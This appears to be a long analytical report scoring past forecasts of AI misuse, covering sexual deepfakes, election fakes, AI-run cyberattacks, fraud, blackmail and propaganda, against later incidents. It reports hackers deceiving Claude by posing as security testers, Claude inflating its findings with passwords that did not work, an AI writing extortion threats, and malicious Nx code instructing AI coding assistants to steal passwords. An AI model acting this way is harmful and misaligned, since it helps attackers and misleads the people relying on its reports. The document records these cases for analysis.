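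A nudify app fails at the first step. A general image generator reaches the third, where its legality depends on its safeguards. This is a large change for a law that classifies most systems by the use their makers state. In 2021, ALLAI had asked for attention to foreseeable uses. The case for this has since become stronger, because an intended purpose reveals little about a tool when people set out to misuse it, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

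One gap in the ban concerns images that prompted it. The ban applies to exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts but not to realistic pictures that leave intimate parts covered. Many of the pictures Grok posted showed women in bikinis. A company could lawfully offer a tool that makes such pictures, at least under this article, unless they also showed sexually explicit activity. The ban would apply to the fully nude images and many of the abuse images.

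Individual users are also largely exempt, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The 2021 draft defined "users" in much the same way. The pupils in Almendralejo would therefore probably still be dealt with under criminal or juvenile law. The ban affects them indirectly, by making the app harder to get.

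Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. If somebody retrains a harmless image model on pornography, the original developer can argue that this took significant technical modification. The person who distributes the retrained version is then responsible, but the authorities may be unable to find them. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the ban also cover misuse of downloadable models and "gateway" sites that lead visitors to nudify tools. It adds that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images, whereas American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours.

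The rules would be easier to enforce against Grok itself. The 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built into very large platforms, and breaches of Article 5 carry fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The recitals justify the change by citing "technological and societal developments" since 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act. The scale and the ease with which Grok's users could produce the images were new, but nudify software was already on sale in 2019. Sexual deepfakes count as a miss for the 2021 proposal, despite the entry in Article 52, because that entry was about people being deceived and sexual deepfakes did harm in other ways. The miss was more a failure of judgement than of foresight, since the evidence was public and lawmakers in Virginia had already acted on it.

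### Elections

Political deepfakes, by contrast, caused much fear, but there was little evidence that they did harm. The fear peaked ahead of the 2024 national elections in more than 60 countries. In a World Economic Forum survey published that January, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years.

Some later attempts closely matched Chesney and Citron's scenario. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovak law restricts campaign coverage just before an election, which made the recording hard to rebut. The leader's party lost the election. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Biden won the primary.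 The consultant behind the call had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

Researchers then tried to measure how much of this there had been.

- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected. In half of them they found no intent to deceive, and they judged that people could have made comparable versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.
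- The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's 2024 general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined.
- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections that year.
- The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found AI in about 6% of some 1,000 false claims about the US election.

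All four counted the fakes people noticed and did not measure how many votes changed. They would miss a fake that nobody identified, or one that circulated in private messages during a local contest. Meta also had an interest in a low figure. Still, the counts come from different countries and methods, and each is small compared with the total of ordinary falsehoods.

An experiment by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger helps explain why. They showed Americans a faked video of a politician in a scandal that never happened. Nearly half believed it, but about as many believed the same story as a text headline or an audio clip. Deepfakes can deceive people, then, but so could the methods liars already had. Researchers who later studied the Slovak case also cautioned against attributing the election result to the recording, because voters had many other reasons for their choices.

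The evidence for the liar's dividend is mixed. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation when people had read about it, but mostly did not when people had seen it on video.

Political fakes became more common in 2025, but there was no clear sign that they had more influence. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a forged news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. In the same month, two members of parliament from the Dutch far-right party PVV turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI images of a rival, Frans Timmermans, and their leader apologised. In 2026 an editor searching Kosovo's local press found a cluster of election fakes for the AIID, which suggests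 that the low counts of 2024 missed many fakes outside the large democracies.

The best-measured harm from deepfakes of politicians is sexual. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 women and four men, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The 46 are about one in six of the female members, but "associated with" is a broad category. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the female members. For 22 members they found pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Other cases were leftover search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. Fraudsters also use politicians' faces in fake investment adverts.

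The election warnings were partly right. Chesney and Citron and the drafters of the Texas and California laws correctly predicted that people would make deceptive fakes of candidates just before votes, at a time when this had hardly happened. The stronger fear, that a fake would decide a national election, has not come true so far, despite dozens of elections in which it could have. The Texas law also covered only video, while the fakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire were sound recordings.

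The European Parliament also gets a partial hit, for an entry on elections so broad that almost any interference would have matched it. The Commission left elections to other laws, but its labelling duty did cover faked recordings of candidates. The duty suits this harm better than it suits sexual deepfakes, since voters who know that a recording is fake have much less reason to act on it. But the duty depends on the cooperation of people like the New Hampshire consultant, who had disguised the call as coming from a local Democrat and had no reason to say that the voice was artificial.

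## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and the cyberattacks that followed

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed 19 ways people might soon use AI to attack others, including automated hacking, faked videos of politicians and exploding robots. Much of Annex III named uses that had already caused harm, but in February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI. Their predictions about hacking are therefore a better test of foresight than Annex III.

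### What the authors expected

The 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks, companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. Two authors from OpenAI, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Hackers have since misused Anthropic's model, Claude, in several of the best-documented attacks.

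The authors considered only deliberate harm, so the test models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 fall outside their forecast. They also limited themselves to technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, which means by February 2023. They expected AI to change attacks in three ways:

- **Existing threats would expand.** Some attacks need skilled labour, such as an email researched and written for one victim. Once software does that work, more people can afford to attack, more often and against less valuable targets.
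- **New threats would appear.** Software can do things that people cannot, such as imitate almost anyone's voice or steer thousands of small drones at once. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses.
- **The character of threats would change.** Attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

The 2018 report applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, and illustrated each domain with short scenarios. It warned that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen, but most are specific enough to compare with later events.

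### Hacking

In early 2018 the only AI-based attacks on record were demonstrations by security researchers. One team had built a program that studied people's interests on Twitter and wrote them tailored messages containing a link, and many of them clicked it. In a survey at the security conference Black Hat, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. No firmly documented case emerged in that time.

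*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, starts in January 2023, just before the end of the five-year period the report considered.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

All five entries for 2023 involve cloned voices or faces. Criminals had reportedly tried this kind of fraud as early as 2019. Like the incident databases, the ledger includes only published cases, so it may exaggerate the growth. Of its 289 entries, 201 have only one independent publisher.

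Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and set several copies of Claude to work on them at once. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by value. People approved the main steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

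Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a critical discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They also had to deceive it by posing as employees of security firms who were testing a client's defences. The hackers were exploiting a weakness in the AI system they were using, whereas Brundage and colleagues had mainly expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in their victims' AI systems.

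In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), a team that tracks hackers, was still describing AI mainly as a source of productivity gains for attackers in the last months of 2025. More independent attacks soon followed:

- AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to Google research reported in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.
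- In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent had allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data, as described by Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*.
- In November, Google's analysts described what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. A Russian-speaking group had built a system that compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, and then wrote and launched an attack. Data from French media, entertainment and education websites turned up on the group's server, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

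The strongest evidence that AI makes hackers more effective comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to rewrite the software until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority. Brundage and colleagues had described almost the same process in 2018, suggesting that attackers could produce many variants of a program and test which ones best evaded security tools.

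The same cases support the prediction that more people would become able to carry out attacks. Criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A politically motivated hacker, using stolen access to AI services, attacked several victims in a sustained campaign that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misuse, and it sees only what people do with its own models. But it had little to gain from reporting how much Claude had helped the attackers.

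A counterexample comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It traced a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose targets and started attacks by itself. But the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work.

The evidence on how attacks are changing is also mixed. The Russian espionage group chose its victims carefully, but many criminals scanned the internet for anything vulnerable. Anthropic no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a reliable clue to who is behind it, which fits the forecast that attacks would be harder to trace. But the tools Google described in November leave conspicuous traces, and an AI company can read the instructions its customers give the model, whereas investigators usually can't see what an attacker tells a human accomplice.

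### The flood of software flaws

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to speed up the search for software flaws, for defenders as well as attackers. It has done so, and both groups now use it. The security firm VulnCheck reports that more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of them, a share that has barely changed.

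If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Defenders have to repair each of these urgently, and small organisations are the least able to keep up. But attackers may have found and used many of these flaws without AI, so the increase does not measure the harm AI has done.

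Flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them are the most dangerous, because no repair exists yet. Google counted an average of eight such flaws a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August alone, Otto reports. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first such attack that the company believes hackers developed with AI. The hackers planned to use it widely, but Google may have stopped them by discovering it first. Many AI-written attacks fail. After a vendor repaired two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

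Tests suggest that AI can already do more than the known attacks show. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These simulated attacks caused no harm, so they are evidence only of capability.

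The most dramatic digital scenario has not come true. Brundage and colleagues imagined a criminal program called WannaLaugh that kept acquiring new ways to break into computers, infected hundreds of millions of devices and forced tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. Criminals now have software that can update its own methods of attack, but no AI-driven outbreak has come close to that scale.

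### Drones and robots

The report's predictions about physical attacks have proved less accurate. In its most detailed scenario, an assassin smuggles a cleaning robot into the German finance ministry. The robot joins the ministry's own robots, sweeps the corridors until it recognises the minister and then explodes. No comparable attack is on public record, although millions of people own robots that can find their way around a building. An explosion in a ministry would almost certainly have been reported, so this counts as a false alarm so far.

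Terrorists had already turned consumer drones into weapons when Brundage and colleagues wrote the report. They cited attacks by the Islamic State and Hamas with remotely controlled drones, and predicted that AI would let drones act independently, so that one person could launch many at once.

Drone attacks have since spread without much help from AI. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a military parade and injured seven soldiers. In November 2021, a drone attack on the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, injured several of his guards. Mexico's army counted a handof attacks with bomb-carrying drones in 2020 and more than 200 in 2022, after drug cartels adopted the weapons. In nearly all the known cases, a person seems to have flown the drone or set its course. A pilot with a cheap video link can hit most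 targets, so criminals have had little reason to use anything more complicated.

A state carried out the attack that came closest to the report's physical forecast. In November 2020, a machine gun mounted on a pickup truck killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. According to *The New York Times*, an Israeli operator more than 1,000 miles away fired it over a satellite link, while software corrected the aim for the signal delay and the truck's movement. The attack partly matched the forecast. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had predicted both self-aiming rifles and attackers far from the scene, but it also predicted that such weapons would give unskilled people the abilities of experts, and this operation took a skilled intelligence service months to prepare.

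AI may also help people develop weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists weapons software among the projects that Anthropic shut down. These projects are evidence that some people intended to develop weapons with AI, but they are not themselves attacks.

### Surveillance and propaganda

In one of the 2018 report's political scenarios, a man named Avinash posts angry messages about corruption and orders materials for a protest. The next day, police arrest him because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat. The scenario was accurate, but it described a known harm. Human Rights Watch had reported in November 2017 that Chinese police were building databases to track dissidents. Days after the 2018 report came out, the organisation described a system in Xinjiang that picked out people for investigation,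 some of whom the police then detained. More recently, commercial chatbots have become available for such projects, and Anthropic's cases from 2026 include attempts to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

Brundage and colleagues made a riskier prediction about propaganda, that AI would write the material itself and adapt it to each reader. In 2018, governments already used automated accounts to spread political messages, but people or simple rule-based programs wrote most of them.

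The first well-measured case dates from September 2023. Researchers at Clemson University found that a pro-Russian website posing as an American news outlet had begun to write its articles with an OpenAI model. The site then published more articles on more subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which had gained a much larger audience by using OpenAI's models.

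OpenAI's account of 8 October 2026, reported by the news site The Record, describes more successful operations, but their success did not come from the automation that the 2018 report warned about. Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The group's AI-written social media comments were much closer to the 2018 scenario, but drew little attention.

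The parts that worked relied on the old method of getting false material into places people trust. AI made the forgeries cheaper to produce, but a front organisation and willing editors gave them an audience.

There is less evidence for personalised propaganda. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that described a system for profiling individuals and writing posts to suit them. The researchers believed the company had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but nobody has measured an effect. Such messages are also hard to detect, because each person sees a different one.

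### Right, but early

The table compares eight of the predictions with the first solid case of each. The five-year horizon ended in February 2023.

| Prediction | First solid case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries out most of a hacking campaign | September 2025 | Hit |
| AI helps attackers to find or exploit unknown flaws | Announced in May 2026 | Hit |
| Terrorists arm consumer drones | Before 2018 | Known harm |
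| Attackers disguise a bomb as a service robot | None | False alarm |
| Software lets a distant attacker aim a gun | November 2020 | Partial hit |
| States automate the surveillance of dissidents | Before 2018 | Known harm |
| AI writes propaganda | September 2023 | Hit |
| AI adapts propaganda to each reader | Documents published in 2025 | Partial hit |

All three predictions that fully came true did so after the report's time horizon, by seven months for propaganda and by about two and a half to three years for hacking. Predictions that required AI to act more independently took longer to come true. Cloning a voice requires only one convincing imitation, and criminals reportedly managed it within about a year of the report. Propaganda requires a steady supply of plausible text. Breaking into a company requires dozens of steps, each dependent on the one before, and AI could not reliably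 do this until the mid-2020s.

Attackers may have used AI earlier without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues noted that investigators often cannot tell AI from human work or simple automation. AI companies now catch many hackers by monitoring their own customers, which nobody could do before such services existed. But undetected cases can hardly explain the whole delay in AI hacking. No model defeated the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026, so AI was probably not secretly running whole attacks on well-defended companies years before.

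The authors could reply that they had limited which technologies they considered and never promised attacks by 2023. This defence works for propaganda, since ChatGPT could already write it in 2022. It is weaker for hacking, because they wrote that attacks using machine learning were likely "soon", and the experts they cited expected them within a year.

A warning that comes several years early is much more useful to people preparing defences than a late one. The report also suggested that companies could offer AI as a service while keeping the model itself on their own computers, which would make misuse easier to prevent. Anthropic sells Claude this way, and it was able to ban the accounts behind the 2025 campaign. Companies can't cut off access to models that hackers run on their own machines, and the Russian-speaking group that Google described in November used some of those.

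## Two surveys that ranked the dangers: a crime workshop and a poll of Americans

The 2018 report on malicious uses described many possible attacks but did not rank them by priority. A British workshop on crime and a national poll of Americans did rank their entries, so we can compare both the entries and their order with the harms that followed.

### How the workshop ranked 20 crimes

In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, a research centre in London, held a two-day workshop with 31 people. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector (including the police and the National Cyber Security Centre) and seven from companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead, and a little over half of that period has passed. University College London's press release on the results, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), reported 20 ways to use AI for crime. The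 organisers' summary mentions 18 categories, but their descriptions add up to 20.

The organisers had collected ideas from research papers, news reports and even fiction, and the delegates could add their own. Six small groups then rated the crimes on four criteria:

- **Harm** to victims or to society.
- **Criminal profit**, meaning how far the crime achieves its aim, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation.
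- **Achievability**, given the technology, data and skill the crime needs.
- **Difficulty of defeating** the crime, by preventing it, detecting it or making it unprofitable.

For each criterion, a group placed the crimes on a grid with one space at each extreme and four in the middle, so it could not rate every crime highly. The organisers turned the positions into scores, averaged them across the groups and put all four criteria on the same scale, with an average of zero. They then added harm to profit, added achievability to difficulty of defeat, and took the lower of the two sums as the crime's severity.

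Suppose a crime scores 1.5 for harm, 0.5 for profit, 1 for achievability and −0.5 for difficulty of defeating. The first two scores add up to 2 and the last two to 0.5, and the crime's severity is the lower sum, 0.5. A very harmful crime that nobody can commit therefore ranks low, as does an easy crime that brings little harm or profit.

| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
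| Medium | Military robots, "snake oil" (fraudulent services sold as AI), data poisoning, learning-based cyberattacks, autonomous attack drones, online eviction (shutting people out of essential online services), tricking face recognition, "market bombing" (manipulating financial markets) |
| Low | Bias exploitation, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forgery |

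Impersonation ranked highest overall and forgery lowest. The organisers sorted the crimes into only eight levels, so small differences within a band mean little.

### Impersonation

The delegates imagined criminals posing as elderly people's children on video calls to get money from them, or imitating a voice on the phone to get into a secure system. In March 2019, a few weeks after the workshop, criminals persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000 by imitating the voice of his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer believed they had used AI.

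The best-documented large case involved the engineering company Arup. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. A video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues removed the employee's doubts, but everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. According to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance, and the figures on screen mostly gave orders rather than conversing. In 2019, the workshop's organisers already considered this kind of scripted fake feasible and expected interactive ones later.

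The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest official American figures, based on complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. The FBI had not counted AI complaints separately before, so there are no earlier figures to compare. The table compares AI losses for several types of fraud, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, with the FBI's totals.

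| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions to companies) | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and other confidence tricks | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Jobs | Almost $13 million | $363 million | 4% |

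Victims lost just over $5 million to calls in which a relative appeared to be in trouble, the crime closest to the delegates' first example. Most of the losses in the AI complaints came from investment schemes, where fraudsters used fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives to win trust. But the delegates were right to picture older victims, since people aged 60 or over filed 14% of the complaints and suffered 39% of the losses.

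The FBI applies the AI label only if victims mention AI in their complaint, as PPC Land explains, so it misses frauds in which victims never noticed the AI. The label could also cover some schemes that involved no AI. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot", which the workshop would have classed as snake oil, would probably mention AI.

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, put the true cost of AI fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for AI fraud and for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's figures. The federation seems to have applied one multiplier to everything, which allows for victims who never complain but not for victims who don't realise AI was used. Estimates of scam losses in general vary even more. Fortune's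 *What a fool I was* (2026) contrasts a record $15.9 billion in reported scams with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

Even the lowest figure is large enough to show that the delegates were clearly right about impersonation. They were less accurate about the victims. They expected individuals to be easier to defraud than institutions, so they rated the crime lower on profit than on the other criteria. The Arup fraud brought in about five times as much as all the distress calls reported to the FBI in 2025.

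### Driverless vehicles as weapons

After a series of attacks with cars and lorries in European cities and New York, the delegates expected terrorists to use self-driving vehicles. An attacker would no longer need to recruit drivers and could send several vehicles at once. No terrorist or criminal attack of this kind is on public record.

Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other American cities. Attackers have continued to drive vehicles into crowds themselves, killing six people at a Christmas market in Magdeburg in December 2024 and 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Also on New Year's Day, a soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel while sitting in the driver's seat.

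The delegates noted that an attacker would have to override a car's safety systems, and that barriers and traffic restrictions would stop a driverless car as well as any other. They still rated the attack as highly achievable, which seems to have been their mistake. Companies own the robotaxis and monitor them remotely, so a terrorist would have to break into the company's systems or convert a private car, whereas one willing to die or go to prison can simply drive an ordinary car. The entry counts as a false alarm so far, though the delegates' period runs until 2034 and private cars may become able to drive themselves before then.

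### Phishing and blackmail

Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software by appearing to come from someone they trust. In 2019 most phishers sent the same text to huge numbers of people and relied on a few to respond. The delegates expected AI to write a different message for each person, using details from social networks, and to learn from the responses which wording worked.

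An experiment published in 2024 by Fred Heiding and colleagues supports the first part. The researchers split 101 volunteers into groups and sent each group a different kind of email. For one group, an AI system searched the internet for information about each person and wrote the email by itself. In that group 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic message. Criminals have adopted similar methods. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's report, investment fraudsters use chatbots to hold thousands of personalised conversations at once and build trust over weeks or months.

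This makes tailored phishing a hit, but the official totals do not show a surge. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Losses from business email compromise, which often begins with a phishing message, rose by 10% in 2025 but were only 3% higher than in 2023. Better phishing may produce fewer complaints, because people who do not recognise a message as fake don't report it, or report only the theft that followed. The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit if AI had made little difference.

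For blackmail, the delegates expected AI to search large amounts of personal data for secrets and write a separate threat to each victim. They also thought that it could fabricate the evidence. Both have happened:

- In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude examined the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000, and wrote threats designed to frighten each victim.
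- In February 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky killed himself after someone sent him an AI-made nude picture of himself and demanded $3,000.

Extortion complaints to the FBI rose from 48,223 in 2023 to 89,129 in 2025. The bureau also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, and passed on more than 5,700 that involved minors. None of these figures measures how often the criminals used AI, and many sextortionists have real pictures that they tricked people into sending. Still, the cases are similar enough to what the delegates described that their prediction counts as correct.

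The delegates rated the harm of blackmail as only average because it falls on individuals. That rating was too low, since blackmail can lead victims to suicide, and they often keep quiet out of shame.

### Sabotage and fake news

The delegates also expected criminals and terrorists to attack the AI systems that run essential services, causing power cuts, gridlock or food shortages. Nothing on this scale has happened. The closest case is a July 2023 protest in San Francisco, when activists stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

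Attackers have instead turned AI systems against their owners. In August 2025 someone slipped malicious code into Nx, a widely used programming tool. The code instructed any AI coding assistant on the victim's computer to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The delegates were partly right, since AI was part of the target, but the attackers wanted it to keep working.

Criminals who want to paralyse a hospital or factory have an easier method in ransomware, which locks ordinary computers until the victim pays. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, and the ten most common types hit manufacturing, healthcare and government hardest. As with driverless cars, the older crime worked well enough that criminals had little reason to try the one the delegates feared.

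The delegates were right to warn of AI-written fake news, because governments have used language models for propaganda since 2023, though with little measured effect on voters. The delegates also expected fake news to earn little money, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 sites filled largely with AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later, many of them funded by advertising. Most of these sites publish worthless articles to get clicks rather than to spread propaganda, so their number does not measure deception.

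| Crime of high concern | Strongest evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | Arup fraud, FBI figures | Hit |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | None | False alarm |
| Tailored phishing | Personalised scam conversations | Hit |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Hijacked coding assistants | Partial hit |
| Large-scale blackmail | Extortion of 17 organisations with Claude | Hit |
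| AI-written fake news | State propaganda since 2023 | Hit |

Four of the six entries are hits, a precision of 67%, or 83% counting the partial hit. With so few entries, changing one verdict moves the result by 17 percentage points. A stricter marker could decide that 17 victims are too few for "large-scale" blackmail, which would lower the 67% to 50%.

### The crimes ranked too low

A low ranking meant that the delegates expected a crime to matter less, though it could still happen. So they misjudged the bottom group if any of its crimes did more harm than they expected.

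| Crime of low concern | Why the delegates rated it low | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bias exploitation | Already widespread and often legal | Known harm |
| Burglar robots | Only small, local thefts | No known case |
| Evading AI detection | Not convinced that it was achievable | A Russian espionage group used AI to rewrite its software until security products missed it |
| Fake reviews | Small-scale and local | Reviews containing a chatbot's stock phrases appeared on Amazon in 2023 |
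| AI-assisted stalking | Aimed at one person at a time | A man in Massachusetts set up chatbots that posed as a professor and invited strangers to her home |
| Forgery | AI could not produce a physical painting that would fool a gallery | In 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon that she had not written but that carried her name |

The delegates clearly underestimated two of these. One is evading detection, which has become a routine part of serious hacking, although they were thinking mainly of criminals hiding from police software. The other is stalking, which for them included domestic abuse and coercive relationships. They considered it extremely damaging to victims but saw "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". Complaints of harassment and stalking to the FBI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 9,587 to 21,557, but the FBI does not say how many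 involved AI.

The large number of sexual deepfakes is the strongest evidence against the delegates' reasoning. Each picture harms one person, but the same software can make millions of them. None of the 20 entries names sexual images as a crime in itself, although the organisers' notes mentioned deepfake videos as a tool for blackmail. The organisers remarked that crimes that severely harmed one person tended to rank below those that did milder or vaguer harm to many. The method contributed to this, because the delegates rated the harm of a crime without multiplying it by how often criminals would commit it.

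Learning-based cyberattacks, which the workshop placed in the middle group, now seem to have been ranked too low. The delegates expected AI to probe many systems at once for weaknesses and then attack them together, but were unsure that this was achievable. About six years after the workshop, AI agents have done much of this. Snake oil, the sale of fraudulent AI services, deserved at least its middle ranking. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand.

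### What Americans feared in 2018

While the workshop asked specialists to invent crimes, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford, asked the public to rate a fixed set of dangers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe led the study, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 13 problems that AI might cause and showed each respondent five at random. Respondents estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and worldwide. They also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each problem, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

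Four problems stood out when the Center for the Governance of AI gave likelihood and importance equal weight: surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks, and threats to data privacy. Respondents considered a second group, including self-driving cars, biased hiring, mistakes in diagnosing disease and unemployment, about seven percentage points less likely. They rated bias in criminal justice and critical failures of AI systems another five points lower.

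People rated nearly every problem as important, and the average scores ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62. Ratings varied far more by age than by problem. About 85% of people over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of what Americans feared most, except at the extremes.

The wording also affected the results. "Critical AI systems failures" ranked last in importance, even though the poll described accidents that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The researchers concluded that people must have marked down dangers they thought improbable, since such an accident would obviously matter more than a biased hiring program. They also noted that the top four problems had been prominent in the news. The poll took place three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so concern about data privacy was partly a reaction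 to a harm people had just read about.

### What machine-learning researchers feared in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers about the same 13 problems. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published papers at two leading conferences in the field, and 524 took part. Respondents rated how important it was to manage each problem over the next ten years, but did not estimate its likelihood.

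| Problem | Public, average (rank) | Researchers, average (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 2.62 (1) | 2.55 (4) |
| Cyberattacks | 2.59 (2) | 2.40 (9) |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.58 (3) | 2.47 (6=) |
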